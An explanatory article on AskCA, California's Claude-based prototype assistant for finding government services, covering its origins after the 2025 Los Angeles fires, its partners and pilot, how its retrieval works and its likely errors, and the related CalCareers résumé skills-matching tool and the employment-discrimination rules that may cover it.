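# AskCA, California's AI assistant for finding government services

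## What AskCA is and where it came from

AskCA is an AI assistant that helps people in California find state and local government services. Users type or speak a question at ask.ca.gov and receive a plain-language answer in English or Spanish, with next steps and links. The Office of Data and Innovation (ODI), a small state department that helps other departments design their services, built and runs AskCA. The assistant uses Claude, a language model from the San Francisco company Anthropic. Governor Gavin Newsom introduced AskCA on September 9, 2026, and it is still a prototype. Adult residents can volunteer for its pilot, in which they test the assistant and report back to ODI before any general release.

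The California Office of Data and Innovation's *About AskCA* says there are hundreds of state agencies, departments, programs and websites, and acknowledges that residents often have to work out on their own which to approach. A family whose house has burned down may need federal disaster aid, debris removal through the county, a new driver's license from the Department of Motor Vehicles and unemployment benefits from the Employment Development Department. Few people in that position think in terms of department names, and if they overlook an office, they may go without the help it offers.

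ODI therefore organized AskCA around life events, such as losing a home or having a child, and had the software match each situation to an agency. *Government, made easier* (2026), the launch announcement from the Governor of California's office, gave four examples: finding a job, starting a business, family services and disaster recovery. Technology commentator Chris Cheetham-West compared AskCA with general chatbots in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California launches ‘Ask CA’ AI tool to help residents access government services*. Cheetham-West said ChatGPT and Claude are powerful but were not designed specifically to guide people through government agencies.

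### How a language model comes to answer from official sources

A language model is an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, which makes it fluent on almost any subject. That fluency is useful for a public service but also risky, because a model working only from its training can produce last year's deadline, or an eligibility rule that never existed, in the same confident tone as a correct answer.

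The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and passes them to the language model with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. According to ODI, AskCA's users explain their situation without jargon or personal information, and the system pulls material from state, federal and county sources "in real time", then replies with next steps and direct links.

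If someone asks how to replace a birth certificate lost in a fire, the search should find the public health department's page on vital records, and the model should reduce that page to a few instructions. But the search may miss the right page or find an outdated one, and the model may misstate an accurate page. The link matters because it lets the reader check for these errors.

AskCA also has a knowledge base, a prepared collection of information about services. According to the governor's office, ODI built it "in collaboration with Anthropic's Claude model", and subject experts from across state government keep helping to improve the answers. The two offices do not explain in these descriptions what AskCA uses the knowledge base for and what it uses the live search for. This would matter because prepared entries become outdated unless somebody updates them, and the quality of the live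 search results depends on the agency pages it reaches.

StateScoop's *California launches AI assistant to help residents navigate state services* contrasts this reliance on verified sources with commercial chatbots that simply generate conversational replies. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the big commercial chatbots now search the web too. AskCA is distinct in that it concentrates on government sources and has state employees who correct it.

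ODI lists AskCA's current capabilities as providing resources, explaining complex topics and answering in two languages. FOX 11 reported that it would also help people apply for disaster relief, but ODI's list doesn't include that. In the launch announcement, ODI director Jeffery Marino described "a vision of a service-integrated tool" that would streamline logins and bring departments' services into a single experience. StateScoop described moving from retrieving information to connecting residents with services as California's next test. Texas and Georgia also have automated assistants on their websites, and a similar pilot at Nebraska's motor vehicle department produced more than 3,400 referrals to online services and cut calls by 20% in some areas.

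### From the Los Angeles fires to a prototype

The California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) had worked for years on making government services easier to find before it had a language model to use. The state set up the office inside the Government Operations Agency on July 1, 2019, and made it a separate department four years later, according to ODI's *Legislative Report* (2023). In December 2019, a new team began rethinking CA.gov, the state's main website, to make information and services easier to find and use. ODI's blog posts describe that work through early 2020 and its continuation in the state's COVID-19 website.

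In January 2025, fires destroyed more than 16,000 homes, businesses and other buildings in and around Los Angeles. ODI and the California Department of Technology, which manages the state's shared computer systems, responded with a recovery website. *CA.gov/LAfires* (2025), an award nomination from the technology department, describes thousands of displaced residents and an urgent need for coordinated digital support. Technologists from both departments also worked in person in Los Angeles.

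Research on disaster recovery helps explain why the state went on to build an assistant. One of the technologists told Government Technology that the research had found "there's no one user journey, every disaster is unique". A website with a fixed menu suits a process that most people go through in the same order. But after a fire, a tenant without insurance and a homeowner with a mortgage need different offices at different times. A tool that starts from the person's own description of their situation has a better chance of serving both.

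The California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) was meanwhile hearing from survivors through Engaged California, an online forum for public deliberation. The forum opened in March 2025 with the fires as its first subject and gathered about 2,500 comments over six months. ODI's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* lists better infrastructure, communications and financial support among the participants' most important requests. The state has also used Claude to run Engaged California, so ODI's experience with the model predates AskCA's launch. The governor's office says that AskCA "came from" the response to the fires but doesn't tie it to the recovery website, the forum or any other single project.

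Before the launch ODI researched and tested the prototype with three groups. The governor's office reports them as follows:

- more than 140 fire recovery leaders and wildfire survivors from Altadena, a community that the Eaton fire devastated
- a dozen job seekers at a job fair held by CalHR, the state's human resources department
- more than 100 general testers

The announcement gives these head counts but not how often the answers were right or how many people found the service they needed. The first count also combines survivors with officials and community leaders, who have different needs. Over half of the roughly 250 people came from fire recovery, which fits the tool's origin. Only a dozen were job seekers, a small sample for the life event that AskCA's first live use serves. The governor's office mentions no group of business owners or parents, though some may have been among the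 general testers.

Newsom presented the launch as delivering on a March 2026 executive order on AI. Industry Insider's *State Announces AI Government Services Wayfinder, New Evaluation Laws* covered it alongside two laws Newsom had just signed, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the independent checking of AI systems. Sign-ups for the pilot opened that day, and FOX 11 expected the pilot to start in October. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Conditions of use* (2026) for the site took effect on September 30.

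On October 19 the governor announced a tool on the state's jobs website that uses AskCA's technology to suggest job categories based on a résumé. Newsroom America's *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs* (2026), a repost of the announcement, still calls AskCA a prototype, as did ask.ca.gov in late October. AskCA had apparently not opened to the general public by early December 2026.

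Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a different administration will make the next decisions about AskCA. In a statement quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra describes plans for safety law covering companies that develop AI, but does not mention AI assistants for residents.

### Who does what

ODI develops and manages AskCA and receives users' error reports. The Department of Technology helps with security. Anthropic supplies the model and, under its partnership with the state, gives strategic guidance and technical assistance.

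The state evaluates and improves AskCA with help from U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that lends technologists to governments, and Stanford University's RegLab, a research group that works with public agencies on data and AI. Both joined the work through the California Innovation Council, which advises the state on technology policy, and the Emerging Technology Accelerator, which sets up formal partnerships to design, deploy and evaluate government services. Newsom launched the two programs in December 2025.

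ODI says "independent partners" evaluate quality, fairness and safety. If it means RegLab and U.S. Digital Response, both have close ties to the project. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025) names RegLab's director, Dan Ho, and a program director at U.S. Digital Response, Krista Canellakis, as members of the council's working group on modernizing services. The Government Operations Agency leads that group, with ODI and the Department of Technology. The evaluators do not work for ODI, but they advise alongside it and help improve the product they evaluate. This arrangement is sensible for improving a prototype, but their findings would carry less weight as an outside evaluation of the finished product.

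The last partner is 211, a free telephone and text service that refers people to housing, food and other local help. It does much of what AskCA tries to do with software. California's 211 providers answered 1.8 million calls and texts in 2025, according to United Ways of California's *What It Takes to Keep 211 Running in CA*, and handled more than 41,000 contacts about the January wildfires. Their call volume can reach five to ten times the usual level in a major emergency, and an assistant that answered the simpler questions could reduce their workload.

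The governor's office says only that the partnership "further strengthens AskCA's impact". It doesn't say whether 211 contributes its listings of local services, its staff's knowledge or a number to call when the assistant fails. If AskCA uses the listings, it may have the same gaps. Action Network's campaign letter *Urge CA State Legislators to Fund Critical 211 Community Resources* says 211 service is limited or absent in 15 rural counties, home to more than 722,000 people.

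### The agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic advises on AskCA under a statewide purchasing agreement, whose terms appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). State agencies can buy Claude at half price, and cities and counties get the same discount. Anthropic also trains state agency staff for free, and its developers give technical help. Agencies order through a new Department of Technology portal that lists AI tools and their prices in one place.

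The governor's office first announced this agreement on June 29, 2026, but its AskCA announcement describes the agreement as "announced in July". The July date probably comes from the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), a July 8 release about the same agreement, with the same terms.

Its main purpose is to give public employees access to Claude, which they can use to draft and summarize documents or analyze information. The governor's office named several uses already under way in June, including scanning state software for security flaws and shortening waits at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but AskCA was not among them. ODI should qualify for the discount because it is a state department, but the state has not said whether the discount covers AskCA's use of Claude.

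The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) pointed out that the federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk when California made the deal. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement with California, which offers state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage. Constantin's *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (2026) noted that this came weeks after the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI. The new agreement is for government employees, and there is no sign that it changes the model behind AskCA.

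### Poppy, the assistant for state employees

California has another AI assistant, Poppy, which news reports on AskCA often mention. The Department of Technology built Poppy for state workers, and residents cannot use it. Workers use it for tasks such as drafting routine letters, preparing briefings and checking documents against policy.

AskCA uses Claude, while Poppy lets employees choose among models from several companies, with 11 models available as of December 2025. Poppy relies on official CA.gov sites and searches the open internet only when a user asks it to. AskCA also uses federal and county sources, which it needs to help with disaster aid or local programs.

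Poppy is further along than AskCA. Its pilot ran from September 29, 2025, to June 30, 2026 (California Department of Technology, *Poppy Pilot*), and more than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments took part. Poppy became available to departments statewide on July 1, 2026 (California Department of Technology, *Poppy*, 2026). The state does not appear to have published an end date for AskCA's pilot or the conditions AskCA would have to meet before a general release.

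### What it costs

The state does not appear to have published how much AskCA costs. The closest available figure is the budget of ODI, the office that built it, which the California Department of Finance listed at about $17.6 million and 65 positions for 2025–26. That budget also covers staff training, data projects, Engaged California and the office's other work.

For Poppy, at least, the California Department of Technology's budget request gives a figure of $1 million to expand and operate it in 2026–27. That is at best a rough guide to AskCA's cost, since Poppy serves a workforce of known size and AskCA is for a state of nearly 40 million people. Anthropic normally charges developers by the amount of text its models process and generate, so a pilot with volunteers may cost little to run and a general release much more. Some of the help, such as technical expertise through the Emerging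 Technology Accelerator, is pro bono and would not appear in a budget.

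## Joining the pilot and asking AskCA a question

California residents aged 18 or older can volunteer to test AskCA. Industry Insider reported that there are no other requirements. Volunteers sign up at ask.ca.gov, which checks their age and residency.

### Signing up

Volunteers can prove their age and residency in three ways:

- signing in through Login.gov, the federal government's shared sign-in service
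- sharing a CA Mobile Driver's License, the digital version of a California license or ID card, from their phone
- entering their details directly on the site

If Login.gov can't confirm a volunteer's identity, AskCA shows the error page *We could not verify your identity*, which suggests going back and trying one of the other two methods. Seeing this page doesn't mean that ODI has turned the volunteer down.

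Many people will not have the mobile license. LAist reported that a new law expands the mobile ID program to 60% of licensed drivers. It also reported that most state agencies don't accept the IDs, though AskCA does. AskCA asks volunteers to share the license "from your state wallet", which probably means the CA DMV Wallet, an app from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the California DMV's *mDL Q&A*, some functions, including logging in to a DMV account, work only in that app, so a volunteer who keeps the license only in Apple's, Google's or Samsung's wallet may need another method.

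The California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) may also ask for an email address, username, password and zip code. Its *Privacy notice on collection* (2026) lists these alongside race, ethnicity and other demographic details. Providing this information is voluntary, but ODI warns that leaving it out may affect a person's future use of AskCA.

Joining the pilot also means taking part in research. The California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) may collect testers' opinions or record their sessions, and may ask for a zip code to compare experiences in different areas. Under ODI's *Research participant rights*, testers can skip questions or leave at any time without affecting their access to state services. This should reassure people who depend on public benefits and worry that criticizing the assistant could count against them.

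The pilot takes only adults, but the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Privacy policy* (2026), which covers the site generally, allows people under 18 to use its services with a parent or guardian, as long as they submit no personal information.

### When testing was due to begin, and who can use AskCA now

Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026) on March 30, giving the Government Operations Agency and four departments 120 days to develop a pilot "organized by life event". The deadline was July 28, six weeks before the public launch. The agencies may still have met it, because the order set a deadline for developing the pilot but not for inviting the public.

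FOX 11 reported that the pilot would begin in October, which fits the September 30 effective date of ODI's conditions of use and privacy policy. The state does not appear to have announced when the first testers got access or how many people have joined.

AskCA had apparently not opened to everyone by early December 2026. The exception is the job-matching feature on CalCareers, which uses the same technology. The governor's office said CalHR planned to launch that feature to the entire public, with no account required.

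Residents outside the pilot can reach the same services through 211, the agencies' websites or the *All services* directory on CA.gov, which briefly describes each service and names the department responsible.

### What people can ask about

Three of AskCA's four announced subjects, jobs, businesses and disaster relief, come from Newsom's executive order. The launch announcement added family services.

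The state's descriptions of some of these subjects vary. The governor's office refers to "finding a job", while ODI gives the narrower example of finding a state job. An image of the AskCA screen shows "running a business" as a suggested topic, which is broader than starting one. ODI gives having a child as an example of a family matter.

ODI apparently hasn't published a full list of topics, and the governor's office presented the four subjects as examples. A question about a fishing license or a traffic ticket might get a useful answer, but the state hasn't promised one. Such questions are still worth asking during the pilot because ODI's staff review conversations to find gaps.

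Users can type a question, speak it or attach it as a file. Speaking helps people who find typing difficult, but speech recognition can get names of places and programs wrong, so users may want to check the text if the site displays it. ODI doesn't specify which kinds of files users can attach, but it asks them to leave out personal and sensitive details. Letters from agencies, which users might think to attach, usually contain names and case numbers.

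ODI lists only English and Spanish as languages for AskCA's answers, although Claude can write in many others. Spanish-speaking users may want to ask for each program's English name too, because some agency pages and forms may be only in English.

AskCA is also the wrong place to ask whether to evacuate. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that a different chatbot, made by the state's fire department, Cal Fire, couldn't accurately describe how contained a given fire was and didn't reliably list evacuation supplies. During a fire, people should follow their county's emergency alerts and call 911 if they are in danger.

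Discussing that tool in CalMatters' *California Launched An AI Chatbot For Wildfires*, University at Albany researcher Mila Gascó-Hernandez advised agencies to work out in advance what the public is likely to ask, make sure those questions represent the people they serve, and have members of the public test the chatbot. AskCA's early sessions with wildfire survivors and job seekers followed this approach, and the pilot extends it to many more kinds of questions.

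### How AskCA produces an answer

According to ODI's outline, AskCA takes a user's description, searches official sources, and replies with links. The outline gives few technical details, and the state does not appear to have disclosed which version of Claude AskCA uses, which websites it searches, or what instructions ODI gives the model. However, most retrieval systems work in broadly the same way, so they give a fair idea of how AskCA gets from a question to an answer.

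First, a language model typically rewrites the user's everyday description as one or more search queries. If someone writes "our house burned down and I can't work", the model might produce one query about housing after a disaster and another about replacing lost wages.

AskCA could misinterpret a message like "I can't work," which could mean that the person's workplace burned down or that the person was injured. California has separate unemployment and disability insurance programs for these situations, so a search for the wrong one could produce accurate information that doesn't answer the user's question. A careful assistant would ask which the user meant. ODI hasn't explained whether AskCA does this, but AskCA saves earlier messages during a chat, so users should be able to correct a misunderstanding without starting again.

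The system then looks for relevant text. Retrieval systems usually divide web pages into short passages and rank them against the query. A keyword search favors passages that contain the same words. Many systems also convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If *q* is the vector for the query and *p* the vector for a passage, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

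cos θ = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

A score near 1 means a close match. This method can connect "my house burned down" with a page titled "Disaster housing assistance", even though the two phrases share no words. But a high score means only that a passage is about the right subject. The passage may still be out of date or apply to a different disaster.

ODI says AskCA searches "in real time", which leaves it unclear how current the material is. AskCA may open agencies' pages when a user asks a question, or it may search a stored copy that ODI updates regularly. With a stored copy, it could miss a change an agency made that morning. With either method, its answer could be out of date if the agency hasn't updated the page, and it would miss a local program that appears only on a flyer.

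Official pages vary in age. In the state's *All services* directory, an entry on applying for a REAL ID is dated February 20, 2025, while a nearby entry is dated July 22, 2026. The older entry may still be correct, since some services change little from year to year, but a page that old would be a poor source for the deadline of a temporary relief fund.

Location makes the search harder. According to its privacy policy, ODI may use a zip code to find nearby services, but zip codes don't always follow city or county boundaries, so neighbors with the same zip code may need different permit offices. StateScoop reported that Maricopa County in Arizona and Washington, D.C., are connecting their AI assistants to digital mapping systems to answer questions about specific places. ODI has not described a similar feature for AskCA, and it refers to state, federal and county sources but doesn't mention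 cities, which run many local services.

Sometimes the search finds two official pages that disagree. For example, a federal agency might extend a deadline while a county page still shows the old date. The model could give either date, or combine the two pages into a rule that neither agency has made. The better answer would show both dates and refer the user to the agency that runs the program. ODI hasn't said how AskCA handles such conflicts.

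Finally, the language model writes the reply from the best passages. Even when it has the right page, the model can add something that the page doesn't support. If an agency has written that homeowners "may qualify" for a grant, the model might write that the user does qualify. A link to the page makes the mistake look well sourced, and only users who open the link will notice it.

The knowledge base could prevent some of these errors. A prepared entry can explain things that no single agency's website covers, such as which documents a family should replace first because other applications require them. It can also record that a program has closed even if an old page about it is still online.

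The subject experts help in a similar way. An employee who handles disaster claims will notice a mistake that a software developer would miss. The governor's office says experts are "continually helping to inform the responses", but AskCA answers immediately, so users should assume that nobody has checked the answer they are reading. ODI's team looks at conversations afterward, so its corrections will mainly help later users.

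### A constructed example: an Altadena family

Suppose a couple with two children owned a house in Altadena that burned down in January 2025. They now rent in another county, and one parent recently lost a job. The family and the answers here are invented to show what to look for in a reply from AskCA.

They could begin by asking, "Our house burned down. What help can we get?" But that question leaves out which fire they mean, whether they owned the house, and whether they still need somewhere to stay. Even a good answer would have to be a general list, and much of it might not apply to them.

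A better question would be "We owned an insured house in Altadena, 91001, that burned down in January 2025. We now rent in another county. One of us just lost a job. We need new birth certificates and want to rebuild. What can we still apply for in December 2026?" This adds the details that determine which programs are relevant but leaves out names, the street address and the insurance policy number.

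The family should give AskCA the zip codes of both the burned house and the rented home. Permission to rebuild depends on where the house stood, but food assistance and many family services depend on where the family lives now, because California's counties administer them. If AskCA had only the Altadena zip code, it could send the parents to the wrong county's office.

A good answer would deal with each need separately and name the responsible office:

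| Need | Where the answer should send them | What they should check |
|---|---|---|
| Birth and marriage certificates | The Department of Public Health's request form on the state's LA fires website | Whether fire survivors can still get free copies |
| Lost driver's license | DMV | The replacement fee, and whether they have to visit an office |
| Income after losing a job | Employment Development Department | Which benefit fits the reason the job ended |
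| Permission to rebuild | Los Angeles County | Which rules and fees apply to houses that burned down |
| Losses that insurance didn't cover | Federal disaster aid and any state or local relief funds still open | The deadline for the January 2025 fires |

The certificates are a good test of AskCA's search. The California Department of Technology's *Digital Identification Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the state built an online form for people affected by disasters such as the Los Angeles fires to request free certified copies of birth, marriage and death certificates. If AskCA found only the Department of Public Health's general page, its instructions could be correct for most Californians but lead this family to pay an unnecessary fee.

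To rebuild, the family would need permits from Los Angeles County, because Altadena has no city government. Neighboring Pasadena has its own permit office, and a system that relied too heavily on similar place names or nearby addresses might send the family there. StateScoop noted that the state launched an AI tool in 2025 to speed up building permits after the fires, and a full answer might include whether that tool is relevant to the family's application.

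The date of the fire matters most for federal aid. The government usually accepts applications for only a few months after a disaster, but application pages can stay online much longer. If AskCA told the family in December 2026 to register for help with a January 2025 fire, that advice would very likely be out of date. AskCA should say that the normal deadline has probably passed, link to the federal notice and suggest asking whether any exceptions remain.

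### Checking the answer with the agency

The parents should start by opening the link beside each important claim and finding the statement on the page. A link to the right department doesn't prove that the page supports AskCA's summary. If a claim has no link, they can ask AskCA for its source. If AskCA can't provide one, they should treat the claim as something they still need to check.

Users should then check when the agency last updated the page and which disaster or program it covers. The *All services* directory can help them identify the department in charge of a state service. For anything involving money or a deadline, they should call or write to that department. ODI tells users to double-check important information with the agency.

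Asking a specific question will get a more useful response than asking whether AskCA was right. For the certificates, the family might ask, "We lost our house in the Eaton fire. Can we still order free birth certificates, and which form should we use?" They should write down the date and the name of the person who answered, and ask for written confirmation if a lot of money is involved.

If AskCA gives a different answer from the agency that runs the program, the family should follow the agency. They can report the mistake to ODI at askca@innovation.ca.gov. A useful report includes the question, AskCA's answer and a link to the page with the correct information.

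### Finding a service, qualifying for it and applying

AskCA helps people find services. The agencies still take applications and decide who is eligible, often using documents that ODI tells people not to share with AskCA.

For example, AskCA might summarize the income rules for CalFresh, California's food assistance program, and link to the application. A county office then has to examine the household's income and circumstances before it can approve benefits. The county isn't bound by an answer from AskCA that a family seems to qualify. A family also shouldn't give up just because AskCA suggests that it doesn't qualify, since the model may have gotten the rules wrong or lacked an important fact.

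Asking AskCA about a program doesn't reserve a place or extend a deadline. A person has applied only after submitting the form through the agency's own process. They should keep the confirmation the agency provides.

ODI has not announced any way to apply for benefits through AskCA. Its privacy notice includes "processing applications" among the possible uses of people's information, but in a general list that also covers inquiries and website content. FOX 11 reported that the tool would help people apply for disaster relief, which may have meant help with finding and understanding an application.

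The state wants to go further. In plans dated May 21, the California Governor's Office (2026) described a single online platform that would "ultimately" help Californians identify all the social services they may be eligible for. The platform would only suggest programs, and agencies would still need to confirm each person's eligibility.

### Whether joined-up logins exist

ODI's director included "streamlining logins" in the vision for AskCA. The Department of Technology has already built part of the necessary technology, the California Identity Gateway, which lets different public services confirm a person's identity or eligibility without each building its own system.

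For example, someone who wants a reduced bus fare can start on the transit program's website. The site sends them to the Gateway, where they sign in with an identity service such as Login.gov. With their consent, the Gateway checks a source such as CalFresh records and confirms to the transit program that they qualify. According to Biometric Update's *Get in on California's Identity Gateway, says chief information official*, the system uses OpenID Connect, a common standard that allows one website to accept a login from another. This lets people use one login across the agencies that have joined.

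By June 2026 several services were using the Gateway, according to the California Department of Technology's *Digital Identity Pilot Program* (2026). The largest was a website where Californians can ask data brokers to delete their personal information, and the Gateway had handled more than 400,000 identity checks for it since January. The Gateway also supported discounts at several regional transit agencies and had processed over 1,300 checks for Clipper START, a Bay Area program that offers cheaper fares to people with low incomes. The fire survivors' certificate form uses the Gateway too.

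The state has been trying to extend shared logins to more services. The California Department of Technology invited all state departments to enroll from July 1 (*Digital Identity Services*, 2026). The state also worked with the federal agency behind Login.gov to make federal, state and local services easier for Los Angeles fire victims to reach (MeriTalk SLG). But shared logins still cover only some services. The June list doesn't include the accounts people use to claim unemployment benefits, for instance, so the Altadena parent who lost a job will probably have to sign in separately for that.

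AskCA probably uses the Gateway to check volunteers, although the state doesn't appear to have confirmed this. The data-deletion website offers two of the same methods, Login.gov and entering personal details. The Department of Technology was also working with ODI to let the Gateway read mobile driver's licenses, and planned a pilot for later in 2026. AskCA's sign-up page now accepts those licenses.

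That check confirms only that a volunteer is an adult Californian. The state has not described any AskCA feature that would log the person in to another agency's website. When AskCA links to an application, users will probably have to sign in with whatever account the agency running it requires.

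## Matching a résumé to state jobs

The first live public service built on AskCA's technology is the Skills Matching tool on CalCareers, the website where California advertises state jobs. A job seeker uploads a résumé and gets a list of state job classifications that may fit. CalHR developed the tool with ODI. Governor Newsom's launch announcement for AskCA gave September 30, 2026, as the tool's planned opening date. The tool opened in what the state calls a soft launch, and Newsom announced it on October 19.

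Anyone can use the tool without joining AskCA's pilot or creating a CalCareers account, but it may take some searching to find. In mid-November, the CalCareers home page had a link labeled "Find my Classification" but didn't mention Skills Matching by name.

### Why state job titles confuse outsiders

A job classification is a formal category of state job with its own duties, pay range and minimum qualifications. CalHR's *California Fast-Tracks Hiring* (2025) reports that roughly 2,600 are in use. Every vacancy on CalCareers belongs to one of them, so a person who searches under the wrong title may miss jobs they could do.

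Many state job titles differ from those in the private sector. According to Go Government's *Job Titles and Classifications in the State of California*, a guide for job seekers, an Information Officer I is what a company would call a communications specialist. Other titles sound familiar but are too broad to identify the work. An Analyst II might carry out procurement policy at the Department of Toxic Substances Control or advise on performance management at the Department of Social Services. Departments sometimes add a more informative "working title", such as Finance Services Analyst for an Analyst I.

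The state has been reducing the number of classifications. It merged 67 generalist titles, covering more than 32,000 positions, into eight, effective January 1, 2026. Applicants now have fewer titles to search, but each covers more kinds of work, so they can learn less about a job from its title alone.

The merger also creates a risk that a language model trained on older text will suggest an abolished title, unless the software makes it work from the current list.

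### From a résumé to a list of suggestions

Suppose a woman in Fresno has spent six years writing newsletters and answering reporters' questions for a hospital. Her résumé doesn't contain the words "Information Officer", and this kind of mismatch is typical. The tool should recognize the work she describes and suggest that classification.

Users can apparently describe their experience in their own words instead of submitting a finished résumé. *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs* refers to people submitting "a resume or information" and to a "conversation" with the tool.

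CalHR has given few details of how the matching works. Because the tool uses the same engine as AskCA, it probably compares the résumé with the state's official descriptions of each classification, much as AskCA compares a question with government web pages. If so, it has the same weakness as AskCA, because a résumé can closely resemble a description without meeting its requirements. For example, someone who has written about bridges for ten years might be matched with a bridge engineering job without being qualified to design a bridge.

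The October announcement says in one place that the tool matches people to "available state roles" and in another that it suggests classifications, which may have no vacancies. Applicants should therefore use the suggestions as search terms on CalCareers to find current openings.

### What the applicant still has to do

The suggestions don't make anyone eligible for a job. The applicant should first read the official description of each classification and compare its minimum qualifications with her education and experience.

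Most state jobs then require an exam. Applicants must pass one for each classification, according to the California Employment Development Department, and can then apply for any vacancy advertised under that classification. The California Department of General Services' *How to Apply for a State Job* says those who pass get a letter with their score and rank. CalCareers' *3 Steps To A State Job* tells applicants to create an account for the exam and the application, so she would need an account by this point. If she skips a required exam, the department won't review her application.

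Some suggestions may lead a job seeker to an exam she can't take. People who have never worked for the state can usually take only "open" exams, because "promotional" ones are for current and former state employees and veterans. Exams also close for updates. In November, CalCareers warned that the exams for its information technology series would be offline from November 5 to 17. CalHR has shortened testing for marriage and family therapists and clinical counselors by relying on their existing licenses.

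After the exam she can apply for specific vacancies, and departments choose whom to interview. *California accelerates and modernizes state hiring process* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a new hiring guide under which departments check minimum qualifications only for applicants already selected for an interview. The state expects this to cut screening time per recruitment from about 23.6 hours to four or five.

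Under the new guide, a bad suggestion can waste more of an applicant's time. A department using the old approach might have rejected her early for lacking a required qualification. Now she could pass an exam, write an application and wait for weeks before anybody checks whether she has it. Departments can still use other methods, so the timing will vary, but she should check for herself at the start. If she can't tell whether she qualifies, she can ask the staff at CalHR's Job Center in Sacramento, who help people with CalCareers on Tuesdays.

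### What the early figures show

By October 19, people had clicked to explore the tool about 21,500 times, and nearly 8,000 had submitted a résumé or other information. Dividing the second figure by the first gives:

8,000 ÷ 21,500 ≈ 0.37, or about 37%

This figure doesn't measure how often the tool succeeded. It also doesn't give the share of visitors who tried the tool, because one person can click more than once. The share who submitted something would be 37% if every visitor clicked once, but 80% if 10,000 people made all the clicks.

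The 8,000 figure is uncertain too. The state describes it as a number of people, but the tool has no accounts and starts a new session each time, so CalHR may not be able to tell one person who tried three versions of a résumé from three people.

The figures show interest in the tool. If the soft launch began on September 30 as planned, the tool received about 420 submissions a day before Newsom announced it, a rate of about 150,000 a year. CalHR director Monica Erickson said it would help "hundreds of thousands of applicants". That is plausible as a forecast of use, but it isn't evidence that the suggestions were good.

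Early testers called the approach especially helpful for people new to public service, according to the September announcement, but the state reported testing with only a dozen job seekers. To show that the tool works, CalHR would need to publish figures such as these:

- how often users met the minimum qualifications for the classifications it suggested
- how often it left out a classification that a human resources specialist would have recommended
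- how many users went on to take an exam, apply and get an interview
- how those results compared with similar applicants who searched without the tool

The number of hires also matters, but it would be a poor measure by itself because most people who receive an excellent suggestion will still not get the job. CalHR counted more than 1.4 million applications in the first ten and a half months of 2025, and the state makes about 28,500 hires a year, which is roughly 50 applications per hire.

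CalHR would also have trouble telling which of the tool's users go on to apply, because users don't log in and the state says the website doesn't save their résumés. It could instead ask people who take an exam whether they used the tool.

### How the suggestions could go wrong

A missed match is probably the hardest error to notice, because the hospital employee can reject a poor suggestion but can't see a classification that the tool left out. If her résumé says "stakeholder engagement" where the state's description says "press releases", the tool might not connect them. She could describe her daily work in plain words, try again with a reworded résumé, and also search CalHR's classifications by keyword.

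The tool could also steer people toward lower-paid work, because each classification has its own pay range. Go Government lists Office Technician as the state's equivalent of an administrative assistant. But an administrative assistant may also have managed a budget and written office policies, and so might qualify for a better-paid analyst job. A tool that gave more weight to titles than to duties would overlook the analyst job. Many classifications also belong to a series with higher levels, so applicants may want to read the requirements for the next level up before settling on the one suggested.

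These errors might affect some groups more than others. People with the same experience describe it differently, and the names, schools, clubs and dates on a résumé contain clues to race, gender and age. If the tool suggested clerical work to women and analyst jobs to men with similar histories, users would be unlikely to notice, because each person sees only their own list.

CalHR could check whether the tool treats groups unequally by submitting pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, then comparing the suggested classifications and their pay. It has apparently not published such a test, so there is no public evidence either way. Applicants can delete their name and address from the copy they upload, which removes the most obvious clues but not all of them.

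### Whether employment discrimination rules cover the tool

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. Under them, an employer may break state law by using an automated-decision system in a way that harms applicants or employees because of characteristics such as gender, race or disability, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). It is less clear whether the regulations cover a tool that advises applicants and doesn't rank them for an employer.

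The definition quoted in Data Protection Report (2025) covers software that decides about an "employment benefit" or helps a person decide about one. It doesn't specify which person, and the tool is meant to help job seekers decide which exam to take.

The council's examples strengthen the case for coverage. One is an advertising system that shows cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black workers. Like the Skills Matching tool, this system doesn't rank applicants. It does harm by influencing which jobs people hear about, and the tool could do the same. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, adds that the definition, read literally, includes a fixed questionnaire on a computer, and that the final version also covers AI-generated content.

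On the other side, "employment benefit" most naturally refers to something an employer grants, such as a job or a promotion, and the tool grants nothing. Users can ignore its suggestions, and the state hasn't announced that hiring departments see them. The comparison with advertising is also imperfect, because someone who never sees an advertisement may not know the job exists, while CalCareers lets anyone search its vacancies.

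The argument for coverage seems stronger. People use the tool because they can't easily search 2,600 classifications themselves, so their freedom to look elsewhere offers limited protection. But even if the regulations apply, a user would struggle to prove a violation. Waddell and colleagues note that a finding of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, now requires a "substantial disparity" in selection rates, a term the regulations don't define. The tool doesn't select anyone, so a court would first have to decide what to count in place of selections.

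If the regulations apply, CalHR would also have to keep the data that goes into and comes out of the automated-decision system for four years. That would be hard to reconcile with a website that doesn't store résumés or conversations. CalHR hasn't explained the apparent conflict. It may have concluded that the regulations don't apply, or the state may keep some records elsewhere.

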